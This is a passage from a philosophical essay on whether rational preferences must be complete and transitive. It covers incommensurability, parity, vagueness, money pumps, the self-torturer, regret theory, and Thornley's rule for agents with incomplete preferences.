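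Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and, unlike the others, "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and some are so complex that she might prefer to make no decision. She may also be able to rank options only roughly. For example, she might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if those chances were swapped, but be unwilling to name the exact chances at which she would be indifferent. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name them.

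### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a woman is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. She has thought hard about both and prefers neither. If this means that she is indifferent between them, her preferences are complete. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed to test for indifference by slightly improving one option, as Agranov and Ortoleva did in their experiment. Joseph Raz used the same reasoning to ask whether one of two things must always be better or the two equally good. If we add $10 to the clarinettist's salary, the woman prefers the better-paid clarinet career to the original one, since they are otherwise identical, but she still doesn't prefer it to the law career.

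If L is the law career, C the clarinet career and C+ the better-paid clarinet career, then:

1. She does not prefer L to C or C to L.
2. She prefers C+ to C.
3. She does not prefer C+ to L.

Now suppose she is indifferent between L and C. Then she likes C at least as much as L. By statement 2, she likes C+ at least as much as C, so by transitivity she likes C+ at least as much as L. By statement 3, she doesn't strictly prefer C+ to L, so she must also like L at least as much as C+. But she likes C at least as much as L, so by transitivity she likes C at least as much as C+, which contradicts statement 2. So she is not indifferent between L and C. Since she doesn't prefer either of them, her preferences are incomplete.

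We could avoid this conclusion by giving up transitivity, but von Neumann–Morgenstern theory also requires transitivity. So a defender of the theory has to either deny that all three statements can be true of anyone or call the woman irrational.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has examined a version of the argument in which the improvement is huge rather than small. She thinks there is probably a way around this version too. She suggests that if some options really are incomparable, it is because at least one of them is hard to classify as positive, negative or fairly neutral. A life of constant money worries and a few glorious concerts might be such an option.

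### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases, and some invented numbers help to separate their views. Suppose the woman cares only about security and enjoyment. Law scores 8 for security and 4 for enjoyment, while the clarinet career scores 4 and 8. Law has the higher weighted average if security gets more than half the weight, and the clarinet career does if it gets less. The raise increases the clarinet career's security score to 4.1, which moves the break-even weight from 0.5 to about 0.506. Suppose also that her values determine only that the weight on security is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then law scores higher on some weights in that range and the clarinet career scores higher on others, with or without the raise, even though the raise improves the clarinet career's score on all of them.

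Raz explains this by saying that the careers are *incommensurable*. The philosophers Andersson and Herlitz call two options incommensurable when it is impossible to determine how they relate by the usual comparisons, and Raz thinks this is because there is nothing to determine. On his view, no weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is correct, so neither career is better and they are not equally good. Derek Parfit held a similar view of pain. He thought that if one ordeal is much longer and another much more intense, there may be no precise truth about which is worse, because no scale exists for weighing length against intensity.

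Incommensurability is a claim about the careers, and completeness is a claim about the woman's preferences, so whether one is true doesn't determine whether the other is. She might simply prefer law, even if it isn't better. But if neither career is better and they aren't equally good, she doesn't seem to make a mistake by having no preference. On this explanation, her preferences are incomplete, and it is doubtful that rationality requires them to be complete.

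Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that things of value are never incomparable, because there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. In her view, the two careers are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. One argument for parity starts with a clarinet career so dull and badly paid that it is clearly worse than law, and therefore comparable to it. We then improve the clarinet career by small steps until it is no longer worse than law, but not better or equally good either. It seems unlikely that one of these small steps made the careers impossible to compare, so they must still be comparable in some other way. This argument is weak because small steps can add up. The same reasoning would show that nobody ever goes bald, because losing a single hair never makes the difference.

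Parity conflicts with von Neumann–Morgenstern theory just as incommensurability does. The axiom allows only preference and indifference, so someone who regards the careers as on a par, and forms no preference, violates it. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2023) therefore counts Chang among the believers in incomparability, although she rejects that label.

John Broome attributes the difficulty to "better than" being *vague*. There may be no definite answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but on the usual logic he is still either bald or not. Similarly, there may be no definite weight on security, but whichever weight we fix, law is better than the clarinet career, worse or equally good. If the woman's preferences are vague in this way, she has a complete ranking, but there is no definite answer to which ranking it is. The small-improvement argument then fails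 because no weight makes all its premises true. Statement 1 requires the weight on security to be exactly 0.5, and statement 3 requires it to be at least 0.506. She can truly say only that she doesn't *definitely* prefer either career.

Broome also argues against incommensurability. Imagine many clarinet careers in order of salary, with the worst paid clearly worse than law and the best paid clearly better. If the ones in between are incomparable with law, this middle range presumably doesn't end at an exact salary. So for some career near the top of the range, it is unclear whether it is better than law, but clear that law isn't better than it. Broome thinks this difference is enough to make the clarinet career better. But then it isn't unclear whether that career is better, so the range would have to end at an exact salary, which contradicts the presumption that it doesn't.

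Dorr and his colleagues also reject incomparability, but they think Broome's principle is wrong. In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a 5-kilogram crown to a bronze statue that weighed 100 kilograms without it, and it is currently unclear whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is not lighter than 100 kilograms, and it isn't definitely false that it is heavier, so by Broome's principle it is heavier. By the same reasoning, it is lighter than 105 kilograms. But it can't weigh something in between, because at no point is only some of the crown part of the statue. This seems a good objection, and without the principle Broome has shown only that the example *could* be a case of vagueness.

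The remaining explanation is *ignorance*. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) suggest that people mistake not knowing their preference for not having one. Someone deciding where to eat may be unable to tell which of two cuisines he would rather have, and we don't normally conclude that he has no preference. The woman's ranking may likewise be complete even though she doesn't know all of it. If her weight on security is really 0.52, for example, she prefers law, and statement 1 is false even though she can't tell that it is.

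Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) draw a related distinction for outside observers, between people who are intrinsically indecisive and people who have complete preferences that the available evidence only partly identifies. What people say can't always show which is the case. The subjects who told Nielsen and Rigotti that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles may have had a ranking without knowing what it was.

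If someone has a hidden ranking, careful thought should sometimes uncover it, and different ways of thinking should uncover the same one. If one sensible series of questions leads the woman to law and another leads her to the clarinet, the questions more likely created her preference than uncovered it. Bell and his colleagues had this worry about Ms Jones and her cancer treatments. The woman may still have a hidden ranking, because one series of questions may have misled her, but anyone who believes she does has to explain what makes that ranking hers.

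### The case for comparability

Dorr and his colleagues also have a positive argument, based on how people reason with comparisons. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. But if the papers could be incomparable, this would be a bad inference, because Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better. The inference doesn't work for every relation. For example, my carburettor is not part of your computer, but nobody concludes that your computer is part of my carburettor.

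Someone who believes in incomparability might reply that people assume two papers are comparable whenever they use the phrase "as good as". Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus". The sentence sounds fine even if Taylor's paper is better written and Kyle's is more accurate. Nobody would protest that the speaker has assumed the papers are comparable, so this is good evidence against the reply.

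Their second argument starts from another natural inference. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, a good career must be better than one that isn't good. If the salary of a good clarinet career falls by $10 at a time until the career is no longer good, one of those cuts takes it from good to not good. If the small-improvement argument works for the original careers, there should be a law career that is neither better nor worse than the clarinet career just before that cut or just after it. But if the law career is good, it is better than the clarinet career after the cut. If it isn't good, it is worse than the clarinet career before the cut. So no such law career exists.

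It seems arbitrary to say that incomparability disappears at the boundary between good careers and the rest, because we would have to make the same exception at the boundary between good and very good careers, and again between very good and extremely good ones.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to this second argument. One possible reply depends on what people mean by "not good". Suppose a career is good if it counts as good on every reasonable weighting of security and enjoyment, and people usually call a career "not good" only if it counts as good on none of them. Then a good career is better than one called "not good" in this sense, because the first beats the second on every weighting. But if two clarinet careers differ by only $10, one will hardly ever be good on every weighting and the other on none. The lower-paid one will usually fall short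 on a few weightings and still be good on the rest, so a law career can be incomparable with both.

In their 2021 paper, Dorr and his colleagues extend the argument from value to preference. They think that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if she likes it more. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and Finnish speakers naturally express a preference for tea by saying "I like tea more than coffee". "Likes more" is a comparison like any other. So if two things that can be compared must always rank as more, less or equal, anyone who has some preferences about each of two things must prefer one to the other or be indifferent between them.

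This conclusion applies to irrational people as well. The same reasoning rules out cyclic preferences, because "likes more" is transitive, so Tversky's subjects cannot really have had them. If Dorr and colleagues are right, nobody can violate completeness or transitivity, and the woman with the two careers already satisfies both.

She also doesn't learn which career to choose. Dorr and his colleagues attribute apparent gaps in a person's ranking to vagueness or to ignorance of their own mind, and also argue that there is almost always a unique thing a person ought to do. So she may rank one career first, and be right to take it, but have no way of finding out which one it is. The argument gives the theorem the complete ranking it requires, but the ranking is much less useful as a guide if she can't discover what it is.

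### Does choosing show a preference?

A simpler defence of completeness is that everyone ends up choosing something. The woman can't put off choosing a career for ever, and whichever one she takes shows what she prefers.

Suppose she tosses a coin and becomes a lawyer because it lands heads. This doesn't seem to show that she prefers law, since she would have become a clarinettist if it had landed tails. Nor does it show that she is indifferent, which an economist might infer. If she were, an extra $10 for the clarinettist should have settled the matter, but she would have tossed the coin anyway. So her behaviour over several choices can be evidence of a gap in her preferences, even though each choice on its own looks like a preference or a tie.

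A defender could define a person's preferences by what she is *disposed* to choose, as Savage seems to have done. Dorr and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't guarantee completeness. She might be disposed to choose the better-paid clarinet career over the original one, but not be disposed to choose either clarinet career over law, or law over either.

They then consider a definition on which she prefers the option she is *more* disposed to choose, and is indifferent if she is equally disposed to choose both. If dispositions can always be compared, this makes her preferences complete. But the person in Regenwetter's example, who moves between three transitive rankings, would then have cyclic preferences and so violate transitivity, which the theory also requires.

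Choices can also depend on how someone asks the question. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and others on two plans for a polluted beach. One plan would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose between the plans, 48 per cent chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people saw the plans with one figure missing and filled in the amount that would make the two plans equally good. Only 12 per cent gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up.

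Cailloux and Destercke conclude that preferences are incomplete, because they count something as a preference only if it survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. Someone else could say that people whose choices change with the presentation have a complete ranking for each way of asking. That would let a researcher who only wants to predict one kind of choice keep the completeness axiom, and Cailloux and Destercke accept that the axiom may be reasonable there. Having a separate ranking for each way of asking is much less helpful for an ideal, because somebody still has to say which ranking a person should follow.

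Defining preference by choice also doesn't help the woman while she is deciding. She wants to know which career to take, and on this view the answer is whichever one she is about to take. For the theory to guide her, she must be able to consult her preferences before she chooses. They could be her judgements about which career is better, or how much she wants each, but these may not rank every pair of options.

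### Would full information close the gap?

Defenders of the ideal can accept that real people have gaps in their preferences and blame those gaps on lack of knowledge. The woman doesn't know whether she would be bored after ten years in a law firm, or whether she is good enough to join an orchestra. An ideal reasoner would know the facts about both careers and perhaps have no trouble ranking them.

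Even without the facts, a person can sometimes form a preference by taking her uncertainty into account. Suppose the woman thinks there is a fair chance that the clarinet career would be much better for her, and is sure that law would be at most slightly better. She might well prefer the clarinet career without judging that it is better, as Dorr and colleagues note about such cases. But she can do this only if she can say roughly how much better each career might be, which she often finds hard.

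More information does not always help. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiments, people who knew the exact odds failed to rank some pair of gambles about as often as people who didn't. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, gives an example in which the chooser already has all the relevant information. A voter compares two candidates, X and Y, on three issues by five criteria. The table gives the better candidate in each case:

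| | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Better on most criteria** | Y | Y | Y | |

If the voter decides criterion by criterion, X wins by three to two. If she decides issue by issue, Y wins all three. Nurmi infers that she has no preference between the candidates, but this follows only if she is equally committed to both methods. She might have a good reason to prefer one method, or she might just count all fifteen comparisons, in which case Y wins by nine to six. The example does show that she could know everything about the candidates and still need a way to combine those facts into a ranking.

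The woman with the two careers is in the same position once she knows everything about law firms and orchestras. Whether she still has a gap depends on why she had it. If she had a definite weight for security but didn't know it, full self-knowledge would reveal it and close the gap. If her preferences are vague, she would learn that her ranking is indeterminate between 0.4 and 0.6. If the careers are incommensurable or on a par, she has no further fact to discover.

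She could still choose a weight and stick to it. With 0.55 she would rank law first, and another woman with the same knowledge and values could choose 0.45 and rank the clarinet career first. Both would satisfy completeness. But neither could point to anything that the other, or a third woman who chose no weight, had overlooked. A complete ranking would make each woman's preferences easier to describe with a single utility function, but it is not clear that it would make the third woman more rational.

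Savage felt that he had contradicted himself when he noticed a cycle in his own preferences, but a gap involves no such contradiction. The undecided woman prefers the better-paid clarinet career to the original one and doesn't rank either against law, so she has nothing to retract. A defender of completeness therefore has to find fault with her later choices, for example if the gap leads her into a series of trades that ends with a career she likes less than one she could have kept.

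## Do cyclic or incomplete preferences make people lose by their own standards?

Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. The usual example involves a cycle instead of a gap. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and would pay a few dollars to act on any of these preferences. She has a ticket to Cardiff, and a dealer charges her $1 for each swap:

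| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiff | Amsterdam | $1 |
| 2 | Amsterdam | Bangkok | $2 |
| 3 | Bangkok | Cardiff | $3 |

She prefers the new ticket every time, but after three swaps she has the ticket she started with and $3 less. If her preferences stay the same, the dealer can start again. She is worse off by her own standards, because she would rather have the ticket and the $3 than the ticket alone.

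### Seeing the offers coming

The traveller loses because she treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that this version isn't convincing, since a person can lose to a better-informed dealer without being irrational. So suppose the traveller knows from the start which three offers she will get, and works backwards from the last one.

At the third offer she would pay for Cardiff, because she prefers it to Bangkok. Accepting Bangkok at the second offer would therefore leave her with Cardiff and $3 poorer. She would rather keep Amsterdam and be only $1 poorer, so she would refuse. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between Amsterdam for $1 and Cardiff for nothing. She chooses Amsterdam, which is an ordinary purchase of a ticket she likes better.

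Gustafsson's response is to rearrange the offers, in a pump that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). The traveller again has a ticket to Cardiff, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. She can pay $1 to keep Cardiff and send the dealer away.
2. If she refuses, she can swap Cardiff for Bangkok free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap Cardiff for Amsterdam free of charge.

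At the third offer she would take Amsterdam, so at the second she is effectively choosing between Bangkok and Amsterdam, and would take Bangkok. At the first, she is therefore choosing between Cardiff with $1 less and Bangkok. She prefers Cardiff by more than $1, so she pays, although she could have kept Cardiff for free by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't protect her in this case, because she pays as a result of looking ahead.

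One worry about reasoning backwards is that it can require a person to assume she will choose well at a point she could reach only by making a mistake. Gustafsson's argument doesn't require this. Suppose the traveller could reach the third offer without a mistake. She would take Amsterdam there, so refusing Bangkok at the second offer would have been a mistake after all. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without a mistake. She would take Bangkok there, so refusing the first offer would have been a mistake. She should therefore accept the first offer. By adding more offers of the same kind, Gustafsson can make the traveller pay over $1,000,000, as long as small changes in her wealth don't alter her preferences.

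### Sticking to a plan

The traveller could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to that decision. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. It lets her keep both Cardiff and her dollar.

Gustafsson considers six versions of this defence and rejects them all. If she still prefers Amsterdam at the third offer but turns it down, she chooses against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants Amsterdam, she escapes by giving up her cyclic preferences. If the plan makes her unable to accept, she had a way to commit herself in advance, which the original problem did not include. She might instead value sticking to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson replies that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it once her reasons for making it no longer apply.

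Many people would disagree with that last reply, because they value being someone who sticks to her decisions. But resolute choice is an odd remedy for a cycle. The traveller prefers a plan that ends in Amsterdam to one that ends in Cardiff, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Whichever plan she considers, she prefers another, so she has to pick one on some other basis before she can be resolute about it.

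All these arguments depend on a principle that Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still bring about, not on options she has already passed up. A resolute person rejects it because she thinks her past decision affects what she should do now.

### Cycles that contain ties

The traveller strictly prefers each city to the next one in her cycle, but preferences can also fail to be transitive when some options tie. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump does not cover these cases, so it does not fully defend transitivity.

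In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups. No dealer can charge her for a swap between cups that she finds equally good. But he can offer her gambles on the roll of a die:

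| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble Y | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble Z | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Whatever the die shows, she likes X at least as much as Y, and on a 1 or 2 she likes X more. So it seems she should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, she should prefer Y to Z, since Y gives her the better cup on a 5 or 6, and Z to X, since Z gives her the better cup on a 3 or 4. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the dealer can use the pump with three offers.

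### The self-torturer

Some philosophers think a reasonable person could have cyclic preferences. Their best-known example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man who wears a device that can give him pain. Its dial has 1,000 settings above zero. He gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But as White (2017) explains, at setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10,000,000 to turn the device off.

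Quinn thought the man should choose a sensible stopping point and keep to it, even though he will then prefer to go one step further. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reach a solution by applying ordinary means-end reasoning to "vague projects", which a person does not complete at any definite moment. Writing a book is similar, because no single idle hour will stop an author from finishing, but enough of them will.

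Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. If a thousand steps make the man's life much worse, some of them must make it slightly worse, even if he can't tell which by comparing adjacent settings. Gustafsson's coffee drinker example shows how a difference can be real even when direct comparison doesn't reveal it. Coffee with one lump of sugar tastes the same as coffee with two, but coffee with three lumps tastes different from coffee with one and the same as coffee with two. Similarly, setting 501 may feel worse than setting 480 even though setting 500 does not.

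Chappell also notes that money is worth less to a person the more he has, so the first few steps may be worth taking even if a larger number would not be worth it on average. Invented numbers show how this removes the cycle. Suppose each step adds 1 unit of harm, and the money from n steps is worth 25√n units. At setting 1,000 the man has 1,000 units of harm and money worth about 791, so he would gladly return the money. At setting 625 he is as well off as at the start. He is best off at setting 156, and every step beyond it makes him slightly worse off. His ranking is complete and transitive. If he prefers setting 157 to 156 because it feels the same and pays more, he is making a mistake by his own standards.

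This seems right if the man cares about the pain itself. If he insists that he cares only about differences he can feel when he compares two settings directly, his preferences are still cyclic. Duncan MacIntosh defends such a person in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), arguing against the money pump that it is not irrational to have intransitive preferences or act on them. But even if MacIntosh is right about rationality, the man still does badly by his own standards, because he regrets where his choices lead him.

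### Long pains and short ones

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that "better than" itself is not transitive. Their examples start with something like two years of torture. Four years of very slightly milder pain seem worse, and eight years of pain slightly milder still seem worse again. After thirty doublings the pain lasts about two billion years, and after enough steps it is as mild as an occasional mosquito bite. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, an enormously long life with the bites must be worse than two years of torture, yet most people think the torture is worse.

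Temkin's explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. We care a great deal about how long two pains last when they are similar, but hardly at all when one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite.

Gustafsson's pump works for cycles of any length, because the dealer can add an offer for each step. So a person whose preferences followed these judgements could end up paying to keep what she already had. However, Rachels and Temkin are making a claim about value, which a loss in trading does not disprove.

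A better reply is to doubt one of the judgements. Nobody can imagine two billion years of anything, so perhaps the mosquito bites would be worse. Alternatively, one of the steps may not make things worse, because the pain stops being bad enough to ruin a life and doubling its duration doesn't make up for the difference. The boundary is vague, so no step looks like the exception. Both replies explain why the argument is persuasive without giving up transitivity, though it is hard to be confident in either.

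### Regret

Regret theory offers a more practical defence of cycles. David Bell, who with Raiffa and Tversky described the case of Ms Jones, proposed it in 1982, and so did the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. On this theory, a person minds missing something better than what she gets. Suppose she can have one of three tickets, which pay out on the roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
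|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Blue ticket | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Green ticket | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each ticket gives her a one-in-three chance of $10, $20 or $30, so in von Neumann–Morgenstern theory they are all the same lottery. But suppose her regret grows with the square of the amount she misses out on. If she chooses red over blue, she misses out on $10 in two of the three cases, for a total regret of 100 + 100 = 200. If she chooses blue over red, she misses out on $20 in the remaining case, for a total regret of 400. So she prefers red to blue. By the same calculation, she prefers blue to green and green to red.

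Loomes and Sugden did not think this made her irrational. Their view is understandable, because she hates large misses and applies that attitude the same way each time.

One reply is that these preferences are not really cyclic. Winning $10 when she could have had $30 is a different outcome from winning $10 when she could have had $20, so "red instead of blue" and "red instead of green" are different options. But anyone can explain away any cycle like this. To prevent this, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, which leaves open whether regret is rational.

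A dealer might also find it difficult to pump this person. If she minds missing every ticket she has passed up, not only the most recent one, then once all three have been on offer she has equal reason to regret each choice, so she would not pay to swap. She avoids the loss, but only by taking into account tickets she can no longer have, which decision-tree separability forbids. Gustafsson would treat those missed opportunities as sunk costs. But regret is a real and unpleasant feeling, so it seems harsh to call a person irrational for trying to avoid it.

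### A pump for people with gaps

Suppose the woman who cannot rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist has an offer of the clarinet career with a $10 raise. A dealer lets her swap it for the law career, and then swap the law career for the clarinet career without the raise. She has no preference against either swap. If she makes both, she ends up with a career she likes less than the one she started with.

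This couldn't happen if she were indifferent between law and the better-paid clarinet career, because she would then prefer law to the clarinet career without the raise and refuse the second swap.

But she can avoid the loss without acting against her preferences. After the first swap she can keep the law career, which she doesn't consider worse than what she started with. The traveller with cyclic preferences couldn't do this, because at every stage she preferred the option that led to her loss. As Gustafsson points out, a dealer can't rely on the woman to complete both swaps, and may only exchange one career for another.

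He argues that she should refuse the first swap anyway. Law is no better than what she has, and if she accepts it she might go on to choose the worse clarinet career. A cautious person avoids a step that might leave her with something worse than she could have had and can't leave her with anything better. Gustafsson then describes a pump that exploits this caution. Suppose she starts with a $20 raise for the clarinet career, and again accepting an offer ends the dealing:

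1. She can take the clarinet career with a $10 raise.
2. If she refuses, she can take the clarinet career with no raise.
3. If she refuses again, she can take the law career.
4. If she refuses a third time, she can take the law career at $10 less, or keep the clarinet career with the $20 raise.

She has no preference between the two options in the last offer, so she might choose either. This means that if she refuses law at the third offer, she might end up with law at lower pay, and she can't get anything she prefers to law. If she is cautious, she will therefore accept law. So at the second offer she is choosing between law and the clarinet career with no raise, and again she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, then, she might end up with the clarinet career with no raise, and she can't get anything she prefers to the clarinet career with a $10 raise. If she is cautious,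 she will accept the first offer and give up $10 of salary for nothing.

The pump now forces her to lose, but only when she follows the rule of caution as well as her preferences. That rule makes sense only if she can't count on herself to refuse a job worse than one she has just turned down.

### Never choosing worse than what you turned down

The best-known way for people with incomplete preferences to avoid losing by their own standards comes from a dispute about artificial agents. Some AI safety researchers had claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes pursue a course of action that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have taken. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem has this conclusion.

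Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments, which resemble money pumps, show that a person can lose for certain if she bets on degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, but they do not restrict what she prefers. The complete class theorem in statistics does concern policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

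Thornley proposes a rule that people should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, a woman who turns down the clarinet career with a raise and chooses law can't later swap law for the clarinet career without the raise.

The rule also defeats the pump with four offers. If she refuses the $10 raise, the rule stops her from accepting the clarinet career with no raise. If she later refuses law, it stops her from accepting law at lower pay, so she keeps the $20 raise. So if she refuses the first offer, she will get either law or the $20 raise. She likes neither of them less than the $10 raise, so she no longer has any reason to be cautious.

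The rule doesn't make her act against her preferences as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because she likes it less than A, but she likes C even less than B. By transitivity, she also likes C less than A. She would have foreseen this choice and kept A.

A person with gaps in her preferences could also follow the simpler rule of swapping only for something she prefers. This prevents losses, but it can make her miss gains. In a comment on the essay *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley considers someone who can swap A for B, and then B for an improved version of A. If she has no preference between A and B, she will keep A and never get the improved version. Thornley therefore extends his own rule to plans, so that a person who foresees the improvement makes the first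 swap. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a similar rule formally, and requires that an agent neither accept sure losses nor forgo sure gains.

John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Why Not Subagents*, objects that the rule relies on people knowing in advance what offers they will get, which they rarely do. Thornley replies that a person can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. If there is an even chance that the improvement will be available after the first swap, and she would take it with probability p, the first swap gives her the improvement with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. She may have no preference between that lottery and A, but then neither choice is worse by her standards. If she had no idea that an improvement was possible, missing it doesn't mean her preferences are flawed, just as failing to buy a winning lottery ticket wouldn't.

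### Choices that depend on the past

Under Thornley's rule, what a person may choose depends on their past. Suppose two women have the same preferences, and each must choose between law and the clarinet career without a raise. One has just turned down the clarinet career with a raise, and the other was never offered it. The rule requires the first woman to take law but allows the second to take either, even though their options have the same consequences.

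Gustafsson thinks this breaks decision-tree separability and that the raise is now a sunk cost. He also considers a similar policy of following one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy never makes a person choose against her preferences, but he doesn't see why departing from the plan would be irrational when she has no preference either way.

This is a good objection to the claim that rationality *requires* her to follow the rule. It is much weaker if the rule is only a permitted way of settling choices that her preferences leave open. She has to settle them somehow, and choosing the job that prevents a loss seems no less sensible than tossing a coin or choosing the job closer to home.

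Gustafsson replies that it is irrational for her to give up the better-paid clarinet career for law, even if she is certain that she will follow a tie-breaking rule in future. He argues that if she did go on to take the worse clarinet career, the two choices together would be irrational, so at least one of them must be. By separability, the later choice is not irrational, so the earlier one is. Since what she actually does later can't make the earlier choice irrational, he concludes that it is irrational even if she keeps law. This is difficult to accept. If she knows that she will keep law, she gives up one career for another that she doesn't consider worse, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting separability or by denying that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice.

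### Does the rule complete her preferences?

Wentworth also objects that someone who follows Thornley's rule will gradually come to behave as if she had a complete ranking, because each time she makes a choice that her preferences didn't settle, the rule limits what she can choose later. Thornley partly concedes this, but replies that her preferences become complete only once she has faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

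Wentworth makes a related objection in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, where the agent chooses a whole plan at the start. He suggests that such an agent has filled in all the gaps in its preferences at once, and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The reply is that choosing an option doesn't reveal a preference for it. Suppose an agent can choose between A, an improved version of A, and B. It takes B today, but might take the improved A if it had the same choice again.

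This reply seems right for the woman with the two careers. She turned down the clarinet career with the $10 raise, so she must refuse it without the raise. But if someone offers her the raise again, she can take it or keep law, so she still has no ranking of law against the better-paid clarinet career. Even if she eventually behaved as though she had a complete ranking, it would depend on the order of the offers and how she happened to respond.

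*Why Not Subagents* argues that people with incomplete preferences can gain by filling in the gaps with commitments before any offers come. Thornley answers with an example about someone who doesn't look ahead and has no settled preference between A and B. Half the time, she can get an improved A only by first choosing B. The other half, she can get an improved B only by first choosing A. If she chooses A with probability p, she misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing herself to A or to B makes no difference. If the improved A becomes available 60 per cent of the time, she can reduce her chance of missing out to 40 per cent by always choosing B. This gives her a reason to predict offers well, but it doesn't show that she values B more than A.

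### Gaps or vagueness

Whether the money-pump argument for transitivity works also depends on whether the woman's preferences are incomplete or indeterminate. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson argues that it fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, as Raz's explanation of the two careers suggests. He thinks it works if they must be complete but can be indeterminate, as Broome's explanation suggests.

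Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, meaning she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Her preferences are then not transitive. In the pump with three offers, the last offer is to swap A for C. She no longer has to accept it, because she doesn't prefer C to A. If she refuses, she keeps A, which she prefers to B. So she doesn't need to take B at the second offer, or pay at the first to avoid ending up with B.

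Now suppose it is only indeterminate how she ranks A against C. Then she prefers A, prefers C or is indifferent, but nothing settles which. If she prefers A, her preferences are transitive after all. If she prefers C, they are cyclic, and the dealer can pump her. If she is indifferent, he can exploit her with the same trick as with the coffee drinker.

### What the pumps can prove

In Gustafsson's book, the arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness. If his money-pump argument for completeness fails, most of his case for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms fails too. His arguments against cycles don't rely on completeness, so they would be unaffected. They cover both strict cycles and cycles in which some options tie.

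Even these arguments need premises that are not in the representation theorem. The person must prefer each option strongly enough to pay something for it, use foresight, and ignore the options she has passed up. Gustafsson also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that a set of preferences is irrational if it would force someone to do so in even one possible situation, however unlikely. These premises are plausible, and for cycles they seem stronger than the case against them, but someone can reject one without contradicting any theorem.

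The answer also depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose a dealer keeps offering a woman more money. She can stop at any time and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a fee. Even if she satisfies every axiom, she seems to have a reason to accept each offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that with foresight she won't accept them all. But wherever she stops, she could have had more, so he doesn't treat missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality. By that standard, keeping A and missing the improved version doesn't show that a person's incomplete preferences are irrational either.

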